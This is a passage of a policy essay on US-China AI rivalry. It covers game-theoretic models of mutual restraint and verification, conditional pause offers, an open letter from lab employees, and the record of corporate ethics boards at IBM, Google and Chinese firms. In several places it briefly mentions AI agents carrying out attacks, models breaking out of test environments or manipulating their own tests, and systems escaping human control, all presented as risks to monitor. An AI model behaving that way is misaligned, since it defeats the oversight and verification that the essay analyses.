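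On this account, American companies talk about democratic values to justify keeping a commercial and strategic advantage. ABC News reports that China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to create a "monopoly of the AI industry". In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) describes the views of three Chinese researchers interviewed by the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei admits to needing China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as a matter of national security.

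Liu's point closely resembles the American belief that Chinese companies serve their state. Each side treats the other's developers as instruments of a government but expects its own to be judged on their merits. Stan observes that the commerce ministry responded to a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

Chinese scholars also argue that the American framing itself does harm. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, say that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult when governments see every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunction in a foreign AI system for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves more as "co-risk bearers" than as competitors. Both scholars work at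 a Tsinghua centre for security and strategy, and they criticise Washington much more readily than Beijing. Chinese officials use the language of threat too. A day after Amodei's essay appeared, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere (BNN Bloomberg, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026).

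China's complaint makes sense in the restraint game, where mutual restraint is worth 4 to both developers only because they restrain as equals. If a deal froze the American lead, China might prefer an open race that it has some chance of winning. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept an agreement that makes it second permanently, and that the United States would have to threaten China's trade to get an agreement on equal terms. A large American lead could itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought the United States was close to a lasting advantage.

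There may be more room for an equal deal than Amodei's rule suggests. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack considers this a more important advantage than a research lead of a few months, and one the United States would keep if it slowed down. This assumes that US export controls continue to work, and China objects to those controls.

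The two arguments also reinforce each other. A developer that believes its rival's success would gravely endanger the world has what Armstrong and colleagues call high enmity. In their model with two teams, a μ of 2 and full information, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability of disaster from 23% to 42%. People who say the other side must not win may be right about its values, but they make it harder for their own developers to justify waiting.

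### Accidents that harm the racer too

Both arguments seem to give too little weight to the damage a careless developer does to itself. Suppose that racing in the restraint game causes accidents that lower each racer's payoff by 1 on average. Racing alone is then worth 2 and a mutual race is worth 1 to each side, so the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

The threshold falls less if the accidents harm everyone. A developer that restrains while its rival races then ends up with −1, and the threshold is 1/2. A developer that expects its rival to race also expects to suffer the accident whatever it does, so the accident gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a catastrophe shared by all players always cancels out of the decision to race. In the restraint game, the harm cancels out completely only when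 the rival is certain to race, because racing against a rival that restrains creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

So it matters who is harmed when a developer ignores precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that save time and money this way but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. That is a reasonable description of a faulty product that drives away customers, but a poor one of an engineered pandemic, which would harm careful and careless developers alike.

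Countries may keep racing even if they fear an accident that would harm them too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Some people in the industry already work with estimates of that size. In a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Smith concludes that a slowdown would work only if China's leaders also became frightened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a more hopeful view, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

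### Disagreements among allies and neighbours

Democracies disagree with one another about AI safety, so values do not simply follow political systems. The EU requires checks and documentation from companies that want to sell there, while the American executive order of June 2026 rejects compulsory licensing. The United States also briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026. Jacob Helberg, the architect of a US-led technology partnership called Pax Silica, said the purpose was to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Amodei's second step, in which the democracies act together, would take difficult negotiation. It would also leave out many of the people at risk, which is why the Toda Peace Institute, in *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, wants an international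 body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems.

Companies under the same government also differ. Anthropic's representative Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that it was the only frontier developer to refuse service to any company with majority owners in China or other restricted regions, wherever the company is based. Anthropic's chief executive and the American president disagree outright about an AI slowdown. Trump called the demands for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

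Companies in the same country can be rivals too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Both companies are in San Francisco, under the same laws, and their leaders profess many of the same values. His accusation therefore supports the argument from rivalry and counts against treating political systems as the main obstacle to safety.

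Political systems matter more for some promises than for others. Chinese developers must test for socialist values, and neither a Chinese nor an American company can be sure that it could refuse its government's demands in a war. But a government's position can change quickly even if its political system does not. After Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, American developers no longer had to share test results that revealed serious risks, so their foreign rivals had one less reason to expect restraint from them.

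## The view that cooperation needs neither shared values nor trust

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for a lock that prevents people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The two governments did not trust each other, but each was safer if the other's bombs could not go off by mistake. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show why enemies sometimes help each other with dangerous technology.

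People who expect something similar for AI differ over how much rivals could achieve. Some hope that countries will agree on particular practices, each for its own reasons. Others want every country to make its own systems safer whatever its rivals do, and to exchange some methods with them. The most ambitious want developers to hold back together, which they think is possible only if each side can detect cheating by the other.

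### Agreeing on a practice for different reasons

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often mistake misunderstandings between East Asia and the West for clashes of values. China's social credit system, for example, was a set of separate schemes, some aimed at fraud and corruption in local government, but many Westerners believed it gave each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Chinese authorities banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect personal data, yet Westerners tend to assume that China cares little about privacy. Chinese observers often equate the West with the United States, and so miss how much American and European privacy rules differ.

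The paper grew out of a workshop for British, Chinese and Japanese academics, many of whom already worked on AI ethics across borders, so they were probably more hopeful than most. The app ban is limited evidence because a government can restrain companies while keeping its own access to people's data. Clearing up a misunderstanding can also reveal a real disagreement. For example, an English reader who learns what *anquan* covers will find that a Chinese developer's safety tests include political speech.

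For real disagreements, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar point about human rights, which Buddhists and Western philosophers can both support despite very different ideas of a person's place in the universe. In the same way, a Chinese official and a French official might both want developers to run the same tests of whether a model will help with pathogens, the first to protect social stability and the second to protect the right to life.

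The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had already objected that norms without a shared justification could become too thin to mean anything. Johnny Søraker, who supported the approach, acknowledged that such agreements might be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues follow Søraker in replying that a norm is stronger if several value systems support it. This seems right within a single society, where people with different views can all press for the same rule. It is less convincing between countries, because a government that loses its own reason for testing will not continue just because another government still has one.

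Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, developed the idea further, though for a dispute within AI policy rather than between countries. They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with people who worry about much more powerful future systems. They recommended an incompletely theorized agreement when a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon.

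They also point out the drawbacks. People who never discuss their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when the technology changes. A quick agreement may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The parties may also agree on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", when they needed a certification scheme with specific tests. This last danger is serious for governments, which have already published many such phrases.

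One of Stix and Maas's historical models is the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Scientists helped bring it about by agreeing on concrete aims and keeping in touch with their Soviet colleagues. The treaty lasted thirty years without the two sides settling their differences. It ended in 2002, when the American government no longer thought it served American security.

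### Safety in parallel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own security. The two countries would warn each other of new threats and exchange methods for detecting and dealing with dangerous abilities.

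The United States and China each have experience to offer the other. American researchers have worked for longer on testing advanced models, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system for registering and testing them. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how China runs this system, but he does not want it to copy China's rules, many of which conflict with American ideas of free speech. He also opposes relaxing export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that took such measures only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly.

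Sheehan wants the dialogue to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says China takes a risk "very seriously". But over a series of technical conversations, they can usually tell whether the other side has studied the risk and worked on safeguards. Without such contact, leaders in both countries are likely to assume that the other country has abandoned safety to win.

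In the restraint game, conversations like these could make one side think the other is more likely to hold back, even though neither has promised anything. But they are better evidence about the officials who take part than about developers. A regulator in Beijing may understand a danger well while a company in Hangzhou skips the test for it to meet a deadline. Officials may also understand a risk and decide to accept it.

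Parallel effort should work best for precautions that take little time. In the restraint game, a developer that restrains alone gets 0 because it falls behind. But if a precaution is so quick that a developer adopting it alone still gets 2, as much as it would get from a mutual race, the developer should adopt it whatever it expects its rival to do. Running an extra set of tests might meet this condition, but delaying a release by six months almost certainly would not. If the race continues, each country could therefore adopt every quick measure on Sheehan's list and still skip the slow ones. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

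### What rivals could safely share

Exchanging safety methods could also help a rival build stronger models. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, as a safety technique that has also improved performance. Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because developers have no agreed way to measure either percentage and may discover the gain in capability only later.

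They compare four areas of research in which rivals might cooperate. For each, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They judge the first two areas in the table less difficult than the others.

| Area of research | Main dangers | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner may plant a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and reward people who find flaws |
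| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident reports | Governments and companies may shape the standards to suit themselves | Write down only what all sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and research software | A partner may use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | Share general testing software that reveals nothing about national systems |
| Evaluations of models | Testing techniques may improve a rival's models or reveal knowledge about weapons | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as bias and false statements |

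Verification suits cooperation between countries that don't trust each other because it usually aims to confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, rather than to find out everything about a system. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Evaluations are riskier because developers can often improve their products with the same techniques that testers use to draw out a model's abilities. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built this instruction into their reasoning models. A test that scores a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability measure their progress.

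These are expert judgements, not experimental results. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the safest subjects on their list may not be the most useful. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things to exchange would be ways of testing whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control, but those tests are in the more difficult half of the table. If the details are too sensitive, he suggests that the two countries discuss their general approach to testing, which would reveal less sensitive information, though they would also learn less from each other.

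Incident reporting may be a better place to start. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and warn each other when one happens, without explaining how to reproduce it.

### Restraint that each side can check

Even with common practices and parallel effort, a developer could not safely slow down while its rival might be racing. Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries only need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself or help cause a biological disaster. Wagman says they need not agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI.

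Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. The signs could include AI systems taking over much more of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, or a sudden rise in a developer's use of computing power. Because perfect verification is impossible, Wagman aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that both sides do better by complying.

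The restraint game shows how much this could help. Without any checking, a developer should hold back only if it puts the probability p that its rival will do so at 2/3 or more. Suppose it now has a 0.8 probability of catching a rival that races, early enough to resume work and get 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint against a racing rival is then worth

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2.

Its average value is 4p + 1.2(1 − p), or 1.2 + 2.8p, while racing is still worth 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when

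1.2 + 2.8p ≥ 2 + p, which means 1.8p ≥ 0.8, or p ≥ 0.44.

A developer that puts the probability at 60% should race if it cannot check on its rival, but should now hold back.

More generally, let d be the probability of catching a cheat and r the payoff to the restrained side when it does. The threshold is then (2 − dr)/(3 − dr), which gives these values:

| Probability of catching a cheat (d) | Late, r = 0.5 | In between, r = 1 | Early, r = 1.5 |
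|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An even chance of catching a cheat early does more good than being certain to catch it late. But even if developers always caught cheats early, each would still need to think there was at least a one in three chance that its rival would comply, because a developer that is cheated still loses some of its lead. On these numbers, verification greatly reduces the need for confidence that a rival will comply, but does not remove it.

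The calculation leaves out the effect on a developer that cheats, which makes verification look less effective than it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5. Suppose the rival has a 0.8 chance of catching a developer that races alone, and being caught reduces that developer's payoff to 2.5. Racing against a rival that restrains is then worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The threshold is 0.44 again. Verification can therefore make restraint worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone never could.

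Other omissions make verification look better than it is. Inspectors might raise a false alarm. If there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends an honest agreement and restarts the race, mutual restraint is worth 3.8 instead of 4, and the threshold in the original game rises from 0.44 to 0.5. The model also has only two developers, and ignores the secrets they might reveal to inspectors. No one knows the real value of d, which depends on whether one country can detect training in another. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive, and even prompt detection would come too late.

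Wagman's warning signs would also be hard to measure. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the kind of growth that Wagman wants governments to watch for. But Anthropic calculated the figure itself, and it warns that counting lines of code measures quantity better than quality. A developer in another country might count differently, by accident or on purpose, and report that it was far below the agreed limit.

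### Offers to stop if others do

That essay also made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It considered pausing alone much less useful, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. It acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

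In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and had 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

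Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed, according to one estimate based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

The letter is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed it because he believes humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed it but opposes any stop. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of their test environments or future machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people support preparations without agreeing on how bad things were.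 But they would have to settle that question before deciding when to use the tools.

A more basic weakness of conditional offers is that two developers can each promise to stop once the other has verifiably stopped, and both can then keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. The offers also require nothing of a developer until somebody else acts, so a rival learns little from them. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not propose any. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives outsiders a reason to ask who would benefit if everyone stopped where they were.

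Chinese developers have further reasons for doubt. In May 2026, a month before its offer, Anthropic had urged America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It had also reportedly placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The offer could still have been sincere, since a company can want to stay ahead in a race and also prefer that the race slow down. But a Chinese developer would be sensible to ask for more than the company's word.

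The companies have some good reasons to wait. Geoff Penington, who signed the letter from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind them all at once. But in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

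One option is for a developer to be the first to accept inspection without being the first to stop development. It would give up much less than by pausing, and its rivals could then respond to evidence instead of a promise. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is an example. Wagman objects that evaluators inside a company solve the problem for that company, but not between rival governments. If officials in Beijing doubt an American evaluator's reports, they still can't tell whether an American developer has secretly continued development.

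## Do ethics boards and principles bind a company at home and abroad?

Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators from another organisation, but most companies leave ethical review to their own staff. To rely on that review, an outsider needs to know whether the reviewers can refuse a profitable project and whether management applies the same rules in every country. IBM and Google have run ethics committees since the late 2010s, long enough to have a record. IBM is not a frontier developer, so its record is evidence about ethics boards in general but little evidence of how companies handle the most capable models.

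### How IBM's board works

Francesca Rossi joined IBM in 2015 to lead its work on AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to discuss the subject. The company then promised to create a board that would "discuss, advise and guide" and eventually govern its use of AI, according to *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021). The board received its mandate in 2019. It is now called the Responsible Technology Board and also covers newer technologies such as quantum computing. According to IBM, Rossi and Betsy Greytok are the co-chairs, and Greytok succeeded Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer.

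According to IBM, a Policy Advisory Committee of senior executives oversees the board and helps set the company's risk tolerance. The board therefore decides individual cases within limits that top management has chosen.

Most projects never reach the board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees with training in AI ethics who look at proposed projects first. Reed, in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, describes what happens when a focal point sees a possible problem:

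1. The focal point assesses who will use the system, whether it could cause harm or violate someone's rights, and whether it complies with privacy law and IBM's principles.
2. The focal point compares the project with cases the board has already decided, and checks it against a list of uses that always need the board's approval.
3. If the risk is low, the focal point can deal with the case. If it is higher, the project gets a formal risk assessment and goes to the board.

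The board can then refuse the project or attach conditions to it. This lets a small group oversee a very large company, but it depends on the focal points, who belong to the units that want to make the sale. If a focal point underestimates a risk, the board may never see the project, unless the project is on the list.

IBM's ethics board has refused at least one customer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked the company to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. The board, which then had about 20 department leaders, decided that manual checks would work and intrude less on privacy, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery told the US Senate that the board had been "central" to a much larger decision, IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial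 recognition.

Nearly all of this information comes from IBM. Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs, Reed's article is on IBM's website, and Ganapini disclosed that she was working with a team led by Rossi. IBM's (2024) review of the board's first five years covers its training courses, white papers and policy work, but does not include the number of projects the board refused. Without that number, we cannot tell whether the fever-detection case was typical or rare.

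### Google's principles and who could change them

Google published its AI principles because its employees objected to a military contract. Under Project Maven, the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In June, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, it promised not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, according to the Associated Press's *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

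In spring 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. One appointee's views on LGBTQ rights led to a resignation from the council and protests from employees. Google, which had created the council and could close it without anyone else's approval, did so after about a week (ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*). The council had not yet advised on a real project.

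The internal committees lasted longer and had some effect. In 2020, a financial company wanted Google's cloud business to build a system to help decide who should get a loan. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other creditworthiness deals until researchers had made progress on bias. A more senior panel held back new services for reading people's emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures.

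The refusals Reuters reported are better evidence than a list of principles, because Google gave up business it wanted. But the company's leaders could rewrite the rules the committees applied. In February 2025, when several other AI developers were also relaxing limits on military work, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

In *Responsible AI*, a Google post, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) wrote that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology, like mobile phones or the internet, used by billions of people. They also mentioned global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They added that organisations could now look to common standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST.

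These reasons do not support the change equally well. When a technology is used everywhere, a company needs more detailed rules for it, but that is not a reason to drop its ban on a particular use. NIST's framework helps organisations manage risks but does not forbid them to build weapons. Only competition between countries bears directly on military work, and that reason would apply to almost any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage.

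Google (2026) still describes its work as guided by its AI principles, "which we updated last year". A foreign developer that only checked whether Google had principles would have found them in both 2018 and 2026, and would have had to compare the two texts to notice that the pledge was gone. The pledge lasted less than seven years, in a country whose political system did not change, and Google broke no law by removing it.

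### IBM's facial recognition promise and the British contract

IBM says its board governs technology ethics for the whole company, which had more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries in 2021. Rossi told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, that IBM should not take on a project that would damage clients' trust just because the project is legal. This principle could hold across borders, since it doesn't depend on any one country's law. But it does depend on what clients want, and when the client is a police force that wants surveillance, keeping its trust may give IBM a reason to accept.

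IBM's best-known ethical decision came in June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that IBM would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory use of the technology. Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, reported that IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology. Later that year, IBM asked for US export controls to stop foreign governments from using facial recognition to suppress dissent.

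Three years later, IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a national biometrics platform. The work begins with fingerprint matching. Later stages add facial recognition for immigration and then for law enforcement, according to Wilding in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The system compares one person's photograph with a database of many. In September 2020, IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

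IBM denied any conflict with its promise. Its spokesman said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and the platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects. The platform also could not take in video, which a system normally needs to pick faces out of a crowd. Campaigners from Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK rejected this defence. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty argued that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law.

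Whether IBM broke its promise depends mostly on what "general purpose" means. IBM never promised to refuse every one-to-many system, so Mahmoudi's standard is stricter than the one the company set itself. A custom system for one government, with no live video, is arguably not a general-purpose product. But Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* lists a wide range of uses for the platform, including passports, visas, border control and criminal investigations. The contract is much harder to reconcile with the statement that IBM would stop developing the technology, although that statement came from a reply to a journalist, not from Krishna's letter.

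According to TechSpot, Krishna's post about the decision seems to have disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, more than a year before the contract. IBM did not mention the ethics board in its reply to Wilding, so it is unclear whether the board reviewed the contract or asked for the limit on video.

Other American companies openly limited their promises to the United States. Microsoft said in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to US police until Congress passed a law on the subject. Its 2023 policy prohibited use of its face service by or for state and local police in the US. Microsoft could still allow police in other countries to use the service without breaking its word. The restriction may have made sense as a response to American protests, but a reader abroad could easily have taken it for a general principle.

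### American technology and Chinese policing

A 2025 Associated Press investigation into the foreign technology used by China's police drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential government and corporate documents, procurement records, and interviews with more than 100 people. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the country's surveillance apparatus. German, Japanese and Korean companies also supplied it, but on a much smaller scale.

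In 2009, long before it had an ethics board, IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, China's main system for digital policing. One Huadi blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim. IBM also licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell its i2 software, which police use to find connections between people. Landasoft later copied i2 to make its own product, which police in Xinjiang used to decide whom to question and detain. In one week of 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them.

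IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it did not know of anyone abusing the older systems. It said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, banned sales to the Tibetan and Xinjiang police in 2015, and suspended business with Huadi in 2019. It also said it had no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, although leaked emails indicate that IBM's agents sold it to the bureau.

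Most of these events happened before 2019, too early to be a fair test of IBM's board, but they are a better test of its stated values. IBM redefined those values in 2003 to emphasise trust and personal responsibility in all its relationships, yet it went on to work on the Golden Shield. Its 2015 ban covered only two regions. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025) reports that, according to an IBM marketing presentation apparently from 2018, internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou used i2. At least one case came after the board started work. In 2021, an IBM researcher co-wrote a study of AI video analysis with a Chinese police researcher at a company under US sanctions.

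Several other companies continued to supply Chinese police for longer than IBM seems to have done:

| Company | What the Associated Press reported | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019; with its then subsidiary VMware, sold storage and cloud software to police and their data suppliers in Xinjiang and Tibet as late as 2022 | Conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls |
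| Nvidia | Helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to cameras until US sanctions; in 2022 advertised the use of its chips by two others | Does not work with Chinese police; the two later relationships have ended |
| Microsoft | Its software ran in police systems, including in Xinjiang; Landasoft opened an account on its cloud service in 2018 | Found no evidence of knowingly selling to police or the military for Golden Shield updates; Landasoft used a self-service portal, and its data has been deleted |
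| Thermo Fisher | Marketed DNA kits to police as suited to "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" | The kits cannot distinguish specific ethnic groups; sales stopped in Xinjiang in 2021 and Tibet in 2024 |

Microsoft set up an ethics committee in 2017, a year before Landasoft opened its account. Such a committee reviews the projects that staff bring to it and may never hear about a customer who signs up online. The same problem arises when a company sells general-purpose software through an agent or when a buyer copies it. Frontier developers face an extreme version of this problem because anyone can download an open-weight model.

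Most of the companies replied that they had obeyed the law, which is a lower standard than Rossi's. US law banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban does not account for newer technologies or for general-purpose products that police can also use. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist, told the Associated Press that the sales fell into "the kind of gray area that we put in exams". He stressed that he was not accusing any particular company.

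Victims are now less able to test these claims in American courts. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had sued Cisco, alleging that it helped China's government persecute them, which Cisco disputed. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot create new grounds for such suits under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law on violations of international law. It also ruled that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*. The majority suggested that Congress, the president or international bodies might provide a remedy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the decision ended any effective examination of the claims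 under federal law.

American sales to Chinese police fell sharply from 2019, after public outrage and US sanctions over Xinjiang. The companies' principles may have contributed, but the timing suggests that outside pressure mattered more. US export law is probably a better guide to what an American company will sell abroad than the company's values are, though the law also has gaps.

### Ethics committees in China and elsewhere

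Companies outside the United States also have ethics boards. The German software company SAP created an outside advisory panel on AI in 2018, and Sony in Japan formed an AI ethics committee in 2019. Sony also appears in the Associated Press investigation, because it had advertised on the Chinese platform WeChat that it equipped a prison with "intelligent" cameras. Sony declined to describe its business in China but said it respected human rights.

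The Chinese facial recognition company Megvii established an ethics committee in 2019. Later that year, in October, the US government put Megvii and its competitor SenseTime on a trade blacklist for their alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities. Both companies objected. SenseTime established its own ethics committee in January 2020, and Alibaba followed in 2022 with a technology ethics committee that had seven outside advisers. An American reader may well doubt that SenseTime's committee restrains its sales to Chinese police, but the Associated Press investigation gives a Chinese reader similar grounds for doubting American principles.

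These companies set up ethics committees before any general rule required them to. In 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review. The measures require a company, university or hospital that works on AI, medicine or the life sciences to have such a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas.

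The organisation sets up its own committee, but the measures restrict whom it can choose. A committee needs at least seven members, including men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in the relevant science and in ethics or law. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The organisation must also provide staff and money and protect the committee's independence.

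For AI projects, the committee examines how researchers collect and use data, and whether their algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Approval requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the members present. The committee can demand changes or reject a project, and it can suspend one that it approved earlier if the risks change. Three kinds of AI work also need a second review by experts whom the government brings together:

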